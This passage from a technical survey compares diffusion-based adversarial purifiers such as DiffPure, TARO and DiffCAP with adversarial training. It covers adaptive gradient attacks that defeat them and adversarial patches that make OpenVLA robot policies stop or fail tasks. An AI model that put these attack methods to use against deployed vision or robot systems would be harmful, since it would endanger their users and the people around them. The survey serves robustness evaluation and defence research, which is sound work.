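*Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a purifier meant to handle both faint noise and generated images. It first blurs the picture by replacing each pixel with an average of its neighbours, excluding the pixel itself. The blur is supposed to remove the attacker's fine detail and leave the shape of the object. A diffusion model trained to sharpen low-resolution pictures then restores detail in 15 steps. A second version also trains the diffusion model to undo this blur.

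They tested it with a ResNet-50 classifier against DiffAttack and AdvDiff. AdvDiff generates a picture of one class while a classifier's gradient steers the generator towards another. Its "unattacked" column covers pictures from the same generator without that steering, a baseline the NatADiff results lack.

| Accuracy after purification | Generated, unattacked | AdvDiff | Photographs, unattacked | DiffAttack |
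|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 91.5% | 24.8% | 68.2% | 59.2% |
| New purifier | 97.8% | 42.2% | 75.3% | 65.5% |
| New purifier, extra training | 97.6% | 43.1% | 74.9% | 66.4% |

The new purifier scored higher than DiffPure in every test, but the reason differed by attack. Under DiffAttack, accuracy fell by 9.1 points with DiffPure and by 9.8 and 8.5 points with the two versions of the new purifier, so nearly all of the new purifier's advantage there comes from doing less damage to ordinary photographs. Under AdvDiff, accuracy fell by 67 points with DiffPure and about 55 with the new purifier, a real improvement that still leaves most of the attack's effect. Three other diffusion purifiers did about as badly as DiffPure, with 25% to 27% accuracy.

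Dai and colleagues attribute DiffPure's failure to the attacker generating images with the same diffusion models that the defender uses to purify them. Nothing in the attacked image would then be improbable under the purifier's model. This explanation is plausible for CIFAR10, where accuracy with DiffPure was 21.6%. It is less convincing for ImageNet, where the attack used a latent diffusion model and DiffPure normally uses a different one, yet accuracy was only slightly higher.

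Their theoretical argument for the new purifier is weaker than the measurements. They reason that diffusion from full noise must do better than DiffPure's partial process because, by Theorem 3.1, the gap between attacked and clean images is smallest at full noise. But the new purifier guides the diffusion model with the blurred attacked image throughout, so any cue that survives the blur can return in the output.

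The AdvDiff figures also differ from those of Collins and colleagues, who tested the same steering method with Stable Diffusion as the generator. Their version fooled ResNet-50 behind DiffPure on 35% to 42% of pictures, compared with 75% in Dai and colleagues' test. The two studies' success rates for DiffAttack are closer, at 46% and 41%. The strength of an attack on a purifier evidently depends a good deal on the attacker's choice of generator. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their method is still weaker against generated images than against noise. They also find that its output can be low quality, and recommend using the purified images mainly to detect attacks.

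A broader comparison of purifiers under such attacks is hard to find. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) catalogues 18 papers that use diffusion models to attack image classifiers, but the four defences it covers protect language models. It mentions DiffPure and its successors only where they are relevant to an attack.

### Small distortions and frequency changes

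DiffPure does better against other attacks that ordinary norm-bounded training does not cover. On CIFAR10, the pixel-shifting attack StAdv lowered DiffPure's accuracy from 88.2% to 55.0%, although DiffPure had not been trained on distorted images. A network trained specifically on StAdv did no better, with 53.9% accuracy under that attack and 0.1% under L∞ noise.

The StAdv result is stronger evidence than a transfer test because the attacker had access to the purifier and averaged the gradient over 20 random runs. But the distortions were small, and the result may depend on the attack. In the NAPPure tests, DiffPure kept only 23.1% accuracy on CIFAR10 under a different distortion attack.

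Amerehi and Healy tested attacks on an image's frequencies. These attacks alter the strength or position of the wave patterns that make up the image, the pixel values directly, or a combination of these. The figures below are averages over five versions of the attack on ImageNet:

| Accuracy | No attack, no defence | Attack, no defence | No attack, DiffPure | Attack, DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
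| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 7.5% | 70.1% | 65.6% |
| ViT-B | 80.5% | 0.9% | 76.0% | 74.7% |
| Swin-B | 84.6% | 0.01% | 78.8% | 77.3% |

With DiffPure, the attack lowered accuracy by only one to five points more than purification alone. Results for adversarially trained networks were mixed. A ResNet-50 trained with an L∞ limit of 4/255 averaged 39.5% accuracy under attack, well below its 63.9% on unaltered images. A ViT-B trained the same way reached 64.3% under attack, compared with 67.8% on unaltered images, so its robustness carried over almost completely.

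These attacks should not count as semantic. They penalize the L2 size of the change, which keeps it faint, and they use the classifier's gradient without accounting for the purifier. The results show that DiffPure handles many forms of faint change when the attacker has not planned for purification.

The attack changed mostly high frequencies on ResNet-50, but mostly middle and low ones on ViT-B and Swin-B. Photographs vary widely at low frequencies, so the bell-curve calculation predicts that purification would keep much of the change on ViT-B and Swin-B, yet accuracy recovered almost fully on both. Perhaps the change survived but no longer misled the classifier, because the attack had relied on an exact pattern that purification disturbed. The purified noise patches in the DiffPAD tests behaved this way. If so, ACA and NatADiff are hard to purify not only because they change low frequencies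 but also because they need no exact pattern.

### Whether people agree that the label is wrong

Some of NatADiff's successes may be pictures whose true label has changed, and this problem grew when Collins and colleagues gave the two-class prompt more weight. Average success rose from 56.8% at the low weight used in the main tests to 69.5% at the highest weight they tried, but an unknown part of that rise comes from such pictures.

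In their check, 22 people labeled 60 randomly selected NatADiff pictures prepared on ResNet-50, and 91% of the answers named the intended class. If the true label had changed in the other 9% of pictures, and all of those counted as successes on the adversarially trained ResNet, subtracting them would lower the untargeted success rate from 65.3% to about 56%. Changed labels therefore cannot explain most of NatADiff's success, at least on the kind of picture the participants saw.

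The study covered only 148 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, chosen because people recognise them easily. The untargeted attack aims for the most similar class, such as a related breed of dog, and people may disagree more often on classes that are harder to tell apart. Participants also saw the names of both classes, which makes it easier to find the intended object than having to name it unaided. The three answers add up to 100%, so participants apparently could not report that a picture showed both objects.

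Collins and colleagues also attacked classifiers of cat and dog breeds. Untargeted NatADiff pictures made to attack ResNet-50 fooled ResNet-152 in 37.3% of attempts, compared with 10.3% for PGD noise. The human study did not include these pictures, and few people could judge them reliably without training.

The participants saw only NatADiff pictures, so the study does not cover ACA, which also alters content. They also saw no pictures after purification, which is the larger gap for judging DiffPure. A further test could ask people to label the same ACA images before and after DiffPure, without telling them the intended class. If they named the original class both times, the classifier's error would be genuine and the misleading cue would have survived. If they named it only before purification, DiffPure would have ruined the picture. If they named another class from the start, the attack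 would have changed the label and the success should not count. ACA's 57% success rate with DiffPure and NatADiff's 60% could each include all three kinds of case.

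## Tests by attackers who know the defence

In the transfer tests, DiffPure stopped most faint noise, while recoloured and redrawn pictures kept much of their effect. This may be because purification removes noise and keeps meaning, or only because the attackers hadn't designed their noise to survive purification. Designing an effective attack of this kind against DiffPure is hard, and evaluations based on early attempts greatly overstated its robustness.

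### Why DiffPure is hard to test

PGD needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the input pixels. For a plain classifier, one backward pass through the network computes it. When DiffPure purifies the input first, the backward pass also has to go through every denoising step, and each step runs a large network. *DiffAttack* (the 2023 paper on attacking purifiers, not the image-editing attack of the same name) puts the total at thousands of layers. Across that many layers, the gradient can shrink to almost nothing or become extremely large.

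The backward pass also reuses intermediate results from the forward pass, so the memory it needs grows with the number of steps. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) reports that five denoising steps need up to 25 gigabytes with a model that occupies two. At that rate, the 150 steps DiffPure takes on ImageNet would need around 700 gigabytes.

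Randomness is another problem, because the same input gives a different purified image and a different gradient on every run. *Keep It Real* (2025) shows three visibly different outputs for one input and notes that the classifier can, by chance, misclassify an image it normally gets right. One successful attack on a diffusion purifier in that study took two days on two A100 graphics processors.

### Ways to get the gradient

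Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) runs the real purifier on the forward pass but replaces it with a simpler function when computing gradients on the backward pass. The replacement is usually the identity function, so the gradients are computed as if any change to the input produced the same change in the purified image.

Expectation over transformation (EOT) deals with the randomness by averaging the gradient over K runs:

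g = (1/K) · Σ ∇L(f(P(x; ω_k)), y)

Here P(x; ω_k) is the image the purifier returns with the random draws ω_k, and f is the classifier. Testers can combine EOT with any of the methods for computing each run's gradient.

Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second differential equation from the purified image back to the noisy one. It does not store the intermediate steps, so its memory use does not grow with the number of steps. The gradient is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on the numerical solver.

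*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) proposed a surrogate process that removes the same amount of noise in fewer, longer steps. With only five steps, for example, an ordinary backward pass fits in memory. This gives the attacker an accurate gradient for the surrogate, which differs slightly from the actual purifier.

Checkpointing gives the exact gradient for the real purifier. The tester stores only the image at each step, then works backwards, rerunning one step at a time to recover its intermediate results and discarding them after use. This takes extra computation but little memory. *DiffAttack* introduced checkpointing for attacks on diffusion purifiers, and *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) describes a recent version.

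The earlier bell-curve calculation suggests that a purifier keeps most of a change along directions in which photographs vary widely and almost none along those in which they hardly vary. The identity used in BPDA treats both as fully kept, so an attacker who relies on it will use much of the permitted change on fine noise that the purifier then removes. The exact gradient scales each direction by the fraction that survives, which steers the attacker towards changes the purifier keeps. A test with BPDA can therefore make noise look like a weaker attack than it is.

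### DiffPure's scores before and after

Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure with AutoAttack, computing gradients with the adjoint method and averaging each over 20 runs. On CIFAR10, they reported robust accuracy up to 5.44 percentage points above the best networks adversarially trained without extra data. On ImageNet, they reported up to 7.68 points above the best adversarially trained networks.

Later tests of the same defence gave very different results. All the figures below are for CIFAR10 with an L∞ limit of 8/255 and the same type of classifier, WideResNet-28-10:

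| Attack on DiffPure | Robust accuracy | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Square attack, which uses no gradients | 82.81% | *DiffAttack* |
| BPDA | 81.45% | Lee and Kim |
| PGD, adjoint method | 74.38% | Lee and Kim |
| AutoAttack, adjoint method | 70.64% | Nie and colleagues |
| AutoAttack, surrogate process | 63.60% | Lee and Kim |
| PGD, surrogate process | 46.84% | Lee and Kim |
| DiffAttack, checkpointing | 46.88% | *DiffAttack* |

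Replacing the adjoint gradient with a surrogate gradient, with no other change, lowered DiffPure's accuracy under PGD by 27.5 percentage points. AutoAttack, the standard test for adversarially trained networks, was much weaker than plain PGD against DiffPure. AutoAttack is stronger than PGD against adversarially trained networks, one of which scored 66.01% under PGD and 63.38% under AutoAttack.

Lee and Kim found an even larger error for GDMP, a purifier that steers the denoising to keep the result similar to the input. One version scored 74.02% under BPDA and 6.88% under PGD with the surrogate process. The steering made the defence worse, since GDMP without it scored 38.44%, but this barely showed under BPDA.

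DiffAttack adds a second goal to the usual one of causing a wrong label. It pushes the image at each stage of denoising away from the noisy image at the same stage of the forward process. This gives the attacker a useful signal at intermediate steps, where the gradient from the distant classifier may have faded. The table compares its results with the original ones on the same models, and with the best networks adversarially trained without extra data in the comparison by Nie and colleagues:

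| Data and classifier | Adversarial training | DiffPure, original test | DiffPure, DiffAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, WideResNet-28-10 | 65.2% | 70.6% | 46.9% |
| CIFAR10, WideResNet-70-16 | 66.6% | 71.3% | 45.3% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 37.9% | 40.9% | 28.1% |
| ImageNet, WideResNet-50-2 | 39.3% | 44.4% | 31.3% |
| ImageNet, DeiT-S | 35.5% | 43.2% | 32.8% |

DiffPure's lead disappeared on all five. The ImageNet result is less certain than the CIFAR10 one, because Lee and Kim measured 38.71% robust accuracy for DiffPure with ResNet-50, almost the same as the 39.11% for the best adversarially trained network they tested. Their ImageNet attack also ran for only 20 steps, compared with 200 on CIFAR10.

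Under the stronger attack, DiffPure lowered the score of one adversarially trained classifier, whereas Nie and colleagues' original paper had reported that purification improves such a classifier. The classifier scored 69.03% alone, 58.24% with a purifier at t* = 0.1 and 52.97% at t* = 0.2, possibly because the purifier gives the attacker a second network to exploit and produces images that differ from those the classifier was trained on.

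### Repeated attempts and majority votes

A randomised defence can fail on one run and succeed on the next. Most early tests purified the final attacked image once and recorded the result. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) point out in *DiffHammer* that a single run understates the danger when an attacker can resubmit the same image. An image that is classified correctly 90% of the time will be classified correctly ten times in a row only about 35% of the time.

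*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) combined repeated purification with exact gradients. It also identified faults in earlier checkpointing code, such as rounding that made the backward pass use slightly different time steps from the forward pass. With one purification per image, DiffPure scored 48.05% on CIFAR10, close to the two 2023 results. Its score was 17.19% when the image was purified ten times at each step of the attack and any error counted as a successful attack. This standard is severe because a long attack gets many attempts, but it is realistic for a system that anyone can query repeatedly, such as a spam filter.

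A defender can respond by purifying several copies of the input and taking a majority vote. With this vote, DiffPure scored 39.45% on CIFAR10, and 29.69% to 32.81% on ImageNet with a perturbation limit of 4/255. The vote makes the comparison with adversarial training fairer, because an adversarially trained network gives the same answer every time, but DiffPure still scored lower on CIFAR10. Gradient quality mattered as much as before, since DiffPure with the same vote scored 72.27% when the attacker used BPDA.

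Wang and colleagues argued that averaging over all runs misleads the attacker, and that an attack should concentrate on the vulnerable runs. Using exact gradients, Kassis and colleagues found that this helped the attack little on DiffPure (38.28% under the vote, compared with 39.45%) and clearly weakened it on GDMP.

They explain the failures with a theorem that they describe as showing that the attack changes the denoising network's parameters, but the network's weights stay fixed. The learned score is the output of a neural network, and an attacker with accurate gradients can find inputs on which it is wrong. The posterior formula for an ideal purifier does not cover that case. Faint noise that would be improbable under a perfect image prior can still make a real denoiser produce an image that the classifier mislabels.

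### Purifiers since DiffPure

Papers on newer purifiers often report better results than adversarial training, but some of those results have also dropped sharply when retested. MimicDiffusion builds its output from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the process. Its developers reported 92.67% accuracy under attack on CIFAR10. Kassis and colleagues found that the original test had left out the gradient through the guidance, which is the only route from the input to the output. When they included that gradient, the majority-vote accuracy was 25.78%. Pei and colleagues, whose purifier varies the noise by region, also report beating most adversarial training, in tests that used the surrogate process.

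The strongest recent results come from purifiers that optimise the image directly. In *TARO* (2026), Wesego and Rooshenas denoise the current image at a low and a high noise level. The low-noise result u_f keeps detail, and the high-noise result u_c is smoother and keeps less of the attack. The method then moves the image towards

u_c + γ·(u_f − u_c)

and repeats. The factor γ controls how much detail returns, and 1.5 worked best against L∞ attacks. With PGD and 20 runs per gradient on CIFAR10, TARO scored 88.57%, compared with 51.25% for DiffPure and 66.01% for the best adversarially trained network in the comparison. That is also well above the 75.28% at the top of the RobustBench leaderboard.

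The margin depends on the test, however. The main attack took 20 steps and approximated the gradient through the purifier's loop. When Wesego and Rooshenas ran AutoAttack through the full loop on 128 images, the accuracy of TARO's two-level version fell from 88.27% to 71.09%. A variant that adds a model of adversarial noise, taken from their earlier method AAOpt, scored 87.50% on the same test. That model is trained on generated attacks, so the defender again has to choose in advance which attacks to prepare for.

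Against norm-bounded noise, DiffPure has fallen behind adversarial training on CIFAR10 and has no reliable lead on ImageNet. Purifiers like TARO may have moved ahead of adversarial training, but MimicDiffusion's score looked just as good before an attack using the correct gradient lowered it.

### Where the noise goes

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, published in July 2026, examines what purifiers do to a perturbation. The researchers added random noise of 16/255 to a picture five times, purified each copy ten times and averaged the results. They then compared each average with the purified original, one colour value at a time, and sorted the values into three groups:

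- "Purified" values barely moved, whatever the noise.
- "Smooth" values always moved in the same direction, even though the noise had pushed them both up and down.
- "Sensitive" values changed in a way that still depended on the noise or varied unpredictably.

Relatively few values were purified and many were smooth, which is the evidence that purifiers seldom restore the response to the clean picture. Some of the smooth values may be accidental, because five random movements agree in direction one time in 16. The noise was random, so the maps show how purifiers treat perturbations in general, not what a designed perturbation would do.

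The study also suggests that BPDA performs poorly because it approximates the purifier with the identity function when computing gradients. That approximation is reasonable for a blur or JPEG compression, which leaves most of a picture close to the original, but diffusion purifiers make larger, structured changes even to clean pictures.

A separate experiment in the study tested whether an attack prepared on one purifier also works on others. The researchers made the plain PGD images on the classifier alone and prepared the other attacks on a stand-in, a diffusion purifier with only three denoising steps. They then tried all the images on other purifiers. The classifier was a ResNet-50 that the attacker knew, and the limit was 4/255:

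| Attack success | Averaging blur | JPEG | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 13.0% | 10.6% | 4.8% |
| PGD on the classifier alone | 31.4% | 19.4% | 6.0% |
| BPDA with averaging | 77.6% | 54.2% | 15.8% |
| DiffAttack | 92.4% | 78.4% | 60.0% |
| PGD through the stand-in, with averaging | 94.2% | 82.2% | 63.6% |

BPDA worked well against the blur but badly against DiffPure, which fits the explanation about the identity approximation. The simple attack in the last row never used DiffPure's gradients, yet succeeded ten times as often as PGD on the classifier alone. In the same study, PGD with full access to four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers succeeded on 14.2% to 42.0% of images. Those attacks ran for 10 steps instead of 40, so having fewer steps may explain part of the difference.

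### Survival with and without knowledge of the defence

A perturbation can survive purification passively, when the attacker ignores the purifier and the perturbation still isn't removed, or by optimisation, when the attacker searches for one that the purifier will not remove.

Faint noise hardly survives DiffPure unless the attacker optimises it against the purifier. PGD on the classifier alone raised DiffPure's error rate only from 4.8% to 6.0%, but the same amount of noise succeeded on 63.6% of images when it was optimised against the full defence. Noise patches behaved similarly in the tests described earlier. DiffPure removed almost all of their effect unless the attacker had planned for purification.

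The rule that purification removes noise but not semantic changes holds only when attackers do not plan for the purifier. Part of the apparent gap between the two comes from weak tests of noise. Semantic changes are still distinctive because they can survive purification without being designed to. ACA, NatADiff and realistic stickers all kept a substantial part of their effect through DiffPure. The new results do not weaken that finding, because better gradients can only make an attack on a purifier stronger.

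Passive survival matters most when the defence is secret. Secrecy gives only limited protection against noise, however, because an attacker who guesses that the purifier is a diffusion model can prepare the noise on a public one. The guess has to be roughly right. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, noise prepared on an averaging blur succeeded against DiffPure only 7.4% of the time.

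It is less clear whether semantic changes keep an advantage when both sides optimise. Kassis and colleagues designed an attack that passes its changes through a chain of adjustable smoothing filters, so that neighbouring pixels change together. It limits LPIPS, a measure of perceptual distance, to 0.05 instead of limiting a norm. On ImageNet, the attack cut DiffPure's majority-vote accuracy to 0%, compared with 30% to 33% under the norm-bounded attack. Using an adversarially trained classifier did not help, and accuracy on CIFAR10 was 0.78%. These results fit the prediction that purifiers keep smooth changes, which resemble natural variation. But the attack's changes are meant to be imperceptible, so they are smooth but not semantic. The LPIPS and norm limits may also allow changes of different sizes.

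*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* limited its version of the attack to the same LPIPS distance as the noise, so that the two were matched in size. The attack succeeded against DiffPure on 53.0% of images, compared with 63.6% for the noise. This version used the stand-in's gradients and may have lacked the smoothing filters. In a test on 64 images, TARO's variant with the model of adversarial noise scored 90.10% against the smooth attack, so smoothness alone does not guarantee that an attack will survive.

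None of these re-evaluations used visible patches. The adaptive patch tests of DIFFender and DiffPure relied on the same kind of approximate gradients that gave misleading results for noise, and the sticker attack was not adapted to the purifier. The reported accuracies for patches and stickers are therefore probably upper limits, and the accuracy for stickers could fall the most under a stronger attack.

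## Tests on vision-language models and robots

Vision-language models take images and answer questions about them in text, and some robots now use models that turn camera images directly into movements. Researchers have tried adversarial training and purification on both kinds of model, though less thoroughly than on classifiers. Most of their tests used faint noise or patches that do not look natural.

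### Models that output words or movements

A vision-language model takes a picture and a text, such as a question about the picture. An image encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers called embeddings, and a language model uses these and the text to write an answer. A developer can therefore retrain the encoder, or purify its input, without changing the language model. Many vision-language models take their encoder from CLIP, which can also classify a picture by comparing its embedding with those of phrases like "a photo of a dog".

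A vision-language-action model has similar parts but outputs robot movements. Most of the robot tests below use OpenVLA, an open model. It takes a camera picture and an instruction such as "pick up the cup" and outputs seven numbers that specify how to move, turn, and open or close the gripper. The robot carries out the movement, the camera takes a new picture, and the cycle repeats. Roboticists call a model that chooses actions this way a policy.

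When a robot makes a wrong movement, it changes the position of its arm or of the objects around it, and removing the patch does not undo that change. The next picture may then show a scene unlike anything in the training data, which makes another mistake more likely. A classifier does not have this problem when it labels separate photographs, because mislabeling one does not affect the next.

### DiffPure and adversarially trained encoders

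*Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares DiffPure with two adversarially trained versions of CLIP's image encoder, TeCoA and FARE, and proposes a new purifier, DiffCAP. The attacks add norm-bounded noise to digital images, so the results do not cover patches.

The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5. TeCoA and FARE were trained with the same perturbation limit as the attack, 4/255. The caption score, CIDEr, measures agreement with human-written captions and can exceed 100.

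| Defence | Captions, unaltered | Captions, attacked | General questions, unaltered | General questions, attacked | Questions about text in the picture, unaltered | Questions about text, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 115.5 | 3.1 | 74.5% | 0.0% | 37.1% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 88.3 | 35.3 | 63.2% | 31.7% | 20.7% | 9.3% |
| FARE | 102.4 | 40.9 | 68.3% | 30.5% | 27.6% | 10.9% |
| DiffPure | 106.5 | 105.0 | 67.3% | 66.0% | 20.9% | 22.2% |
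| DiffCAP | 120.4 | 116.9 | 70.3% | 68.5% | 28.3% | 28.9% |

DiffPure appears far more robust than the trained encoders, TeCoA and FARE, but the comparison favours it. The attacker used the model's gradients and didn't know about any purifier. Because a retrained encoder is part of the model, the attacker apparently accounted for TeCoA and FARE but not for DiffPure. The tests on classifiers showed that faint noise rarely survives DiffPure unless the attacker optimises it to do so.

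Fu and colleagues ran adaptive attacks only on DiffCAP, with a limit of 8/255. LLaVA's caption score on one dataset fell from 122.2 to 114.9, and the largest drop in captioning was OpenFlamingo's, from 92.4 to 79.9. These attacks used BPDA, which had overstated DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR10 by about 35 points, so DiffCAP's scores may fall further under attacks that use more accurate gradients. The comparison therefore does not show whether purification or adversarial training works better against an attacker who knows the defence.

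The results on unaltered images are more reliable, and they show a drawback that matters less for classifiers. DiffPure lowered accuracy on questions about text in the image from 37.1% to 20.9%, probably because it blurs small letters. DiffCAP reduces this damage by choosing a noise level for each image. It adds noise in small steps until the encoder's embedding almost stops changing, then denoises the image. This took about 1.1 seconds per image, compared with 2.3 for DiffPure. The stopping rule might work badly against a bold patch that dominates the embedding and remains visible under noise, because the embedding could settle before DiffCAP has added enough noise to remove the patch.

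By a theorem in the paper, a classifier will return to the original label once the attacked image carries enough noise, but the theorem's conditions are too strict for the attacks in the experiments. With the noise schedule in those experiments, the classifier's margin between its two most likely labels, measured in standard deviations of a normal distribution, must be at least 6.2 times the L2 size of the perturbation. A full 2/255 perturbation of a 224-by-224 image has size 6.1 on the scale from −1 to 1, so the margin would have to be about 38. Even a classifier that gives the right label in all but one of a billion noisy copies has a margin of only about 12. A high-contrast patch can have a size of up to 173, which is much further outside the theorem's range.

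### An infrared patch and a model retrained on it

In *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities*, Hu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested whether defences could protect a CLIP classifier adapted to infrared images from a visible patch. The patch is a grid of dark curved lines, a quarter as tall as the person wearing it. It resembles neither noise nor an ordinary object. An attack counted as successful if the classifier labelled a picture of a person as anything else.

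| Defence | Model the patch was optimised against | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | Original | 94.3% |
| Image repair, patch location unknown | Original | 45.3% |
| Image repair, patch location known | Original | 24.7% |
| Adversarial training | Original | 15.3% |
| Adversarial training | Retrained | 78.0% |

Giving image repair the patch's location almost halved the attack's success. This agrees with the tests of find-and-repaint defences, in which most of the benefit came from finding the patch. The repair methods were tested only on the original patch, so their figures should be compared with 15.3%, not 78.0%.

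To test adversarial training, Hu and colleagues pasted shifted, rotated and warped versions of the grid patch into training images and fine-tuned a small set of added weights. The model learned to resist that patch, but a new patch of the same type, optimised against the retrained model, restored most of the attack's success. The result is much weaker evidence about methods such as PBCAT, which generate new patches against the current model throughout training instead of training on a finished one.

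All the retraining images showed people, so even the 15.3% figure may mean that the model had become more inclined to answer "person", rather than that it had learned to ignore the patch. The study does not report accuracy on patched pictures of other objects or on unpatched pictures after retraining, either of which would help to settle this. However, the rebound to 78.0% suggests that any such bias was limited.

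The study's title calls the vulnerability "semantic" because the patch also changes what vision-language models write about the picture, not because of how the patch looks. Caption scores fell by 15 to 20 points out of 100, and answer scores by 16 to 23. Hu and colleagues tested the defences against only this type of patch, so the rebound is not evidence that natural-looking patches are harder to defend against than noise-like ones. They did not test diffusion purification. The bell-curve calculation suggests that broad dark lines would survive it fairly well, but infrared images vary in different ways from ordinary photographs.

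Versions of the patch with straight lines succeeded only 7.0% of the time, and versions with randomly arranged cells only 5.3%, so the patch does not work merely by covering part of the person. Hu and colleagues also tested the attack physically by filming a person, 6 to 13 metres away, who wore a cold version of the patch under a coat. The attack succeeded in an average of 71% of frames indoors and 74% outdoors. They tested the defences only on digital images.

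### Adversarial fine-tuning of a robot policy

Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, call adversarial training of large robot policies "practically prohibitive" because of the data and computation it needs. Fine-tuning only part of a policy takes much less. Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, fine-tuned only OpenVLA's image encoder. They trained it to give a patched picture the same embedding that the original encoder gives the clean one. During training, they improved the adversarial patch at every step and started again from random pixels every 1,000 steps, so the encoder was trained on many different patches.

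They tested the policy on LIBERO, a simulator in which a robot arm handles household objects. The patches covered 5% of the picture. The table shows the share of attempts in which the robot failed its task:

| Tasks | No patch, original | No patch, fine-tuned | Random patch, original | Random patch, fine-tuned | Optimised patch, original | Optimised patch, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
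| Spatial | 14.1% | 17.9% | 34.8% | 19.4% | 100.0% | 39.4% |
| Object | 12.0% | 17.3% | 39.2% | 16.0% | 100.0% | 58.6% |
| Goal | 26.9% | 22.8% | 37.9% | 23.0% | 100.0% | 73.9% |
| Long | 48.1% | 49.0% | 74.9% | 50.2% | 100.0% | 91.2% |

After fine-tuning, a patch of random pixels caused almost no extra failures, but optimised patches still raised the failure rate. The benefit of fine-tuning varied greatly between tasks. On the Spatial tasks, it cut the increase caused by the optimised patch from 86 percentage points to 22. On the Long tasks, which require more consecutive movements, it cut the increase only from 52 points to 42. This may be because a longer task gives small remaining errors more time to build up.

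Fine-tuning also helped against UADA and UPA, two earlier attacks it had not used. Average failure rates fell from 97% to 78% under UADA and 61% under UPA. Xu and colleagues do not state whether they optimised new patches against the fine-tuned encoder. If they reused patches made for the original encoder, the infrared result suggests an adaptive attacker could undo much of the improvement.

The attacks could choose any pixels, but the finished patches looked somewhat like robot arms, much as patches against Metzen and colleagues' hardened detector resembled traffic lights. Xu and colleagues suspect that OpenVLA's encoder relies too heavily on the arm's appearance because an arm is visible in almost every training picture. But a patch can work without this resemblance. In simulation, Lu and colleagues transferred patches from OpenVLA to a related policy that normally completed 98% of its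 tasks. The policy completed 41% with a UADA patch that resembled a gripper and 6% with Lu and colleagues' own patch, which did not.

### Natural-looking patches on robots

In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Han, Yao and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of a natural-looking patch on robots. They used a diffusion model to generate patches that look like ordinary pictures but make a robot perform an action the attacker chose, such as stopping. They attacked two policies, OpenVLA and π0-FAST.

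The study tests JPEG compression, reducing the number of colour levels, and adding Gaussian noise as defences in the LIBERO simulator. It does not test adversarial training or DiffPure. Under the strongest compression, the robot still failed in 90% of attempts with OpenVLA and 100% with π0-FAST. With the other two defences, it failed in 98% to 100% of attempts. Without a patch, the failure rates were 23% for OpenVLA and 14% for π0-FAST.

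This result covers only the first half of DiffPure, which is adding Gaussian noise, and the denoising that follows may change the patch. The theory gives reasons to expect the patch to survive, because it came from a diffusion model and is probably plausible under another one, but these experiments do not show whether it would still control the robot.

The results fit the earlier finding that natural-looking changes depend less on fragile detail. JPEG compression removed little of the attack's effect in these tests, though it had removed most of the effect of noise patches on ImageNet classifiers when the attacker ignored compression. But the models and attacks differ, and Han and colleagues report no results for a noise-like patch under the same defences. They measured naturalness with automatic image scores, not human judgements.

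An ordinary picture with no optimisation raised OpenVLA's failure rate from 23.5% to 39.5%, so part of the failure rate comes from having any picture in view. Optimised patches raised it to 100% when the attacker had the policy's gradients and to 86% when the attacker could see only its actions. They also steered the robot towards the attacker's chosen action, which it performed in 82% and 67% of steps, respectively, compared with 25% without a patch.

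Han and colleagues also tried the attack on a real Franka robot arm, which had to put a slice of bread in a basket. When they placed a printed patch in the camera's view, the arm stopped. It resumed when they removed the patch and stopped again when they put it back. This is good evidence that the attack can work on hardware, but they tested one task, reported no success rate and tried no defence.

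### Effects that outlast the patch

The real arm could resume its task because stopping had left the scene largely unchanged. A patch that causes wrong movements may do more lasting harm. In *Beyond Patch Removal*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured this in the LIBERO simulator using Xu and colleagues' attack. The patches were digital and did not have to look natural.

Wu and colleagues mainly attacked OpenVLA-OFT, a faster version of OpenVLA that plans eight movements at a time. At 20 movements per second, each group of eight takes 0.4 seconds. They waited until the patch clearly affected the robot's movements, let the attack continue for a set time, then removed the patch and recorded whether the robot finished its task within the remaining steps.

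A robot might fail after any disturbance, so they ran three comparisons. In one, a patch with random content covered the same part of the picture. In the other two, there was no patch, but the researchers added errors to the robot's movements that were as large as those the adversarial patch caused. These errors pointed either in a new random direction each time or in one fixed direction. The table shows how often the robot completed the Long tasks after the disturbance ended:

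| Extra time under attack | Adversarial patch | Random patch | Equal errors, changing direction | Equal errors, fixed direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.9% | 94.8% | 97.4% | 92.2% |
| 0.4 seconds | 70.7% | 93.3% | 97.3% | 96.0% |
| 0.8 seconds | 64.9% | 94.6% | 93.2% | 94.6% |
| 2 seconds | 36.2% | 95.7% | 89.9% | 87.0% |

Without any disturbance, the robot completed all of these attempts. Two more seconds of the adversarial patch caused nearly two thirds of them to fail, even though the robot saw clean pictures afterward. Errors of the same size in other directions did far less harm. The Goal tasks gave a similar result after two seconds, with 39.3% success after the adversarial patch and 85.4% after errors in a fixed direction. The experiments do not show why the adversarial movements are so hard to recover from.

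Some of the failed attempts might have succeeded if the robot had been allowed more steps. Every one of them ended because the robot reached its step limit, and no object left the workspace.

A purifier that removed the patch perfectly but started two seconds late would leave the robot in the situation shown in the last row. Purifying every picture from the start would avoid this but would be hard to do fast enough. DiffCAP takes 1.1 seconds per image, almost three times as long as OpenVLA-OFT takes to carry out a group of movements, and the policy uses two cameras. The robot could wait for each purified picture, but it would then work much more slowly.

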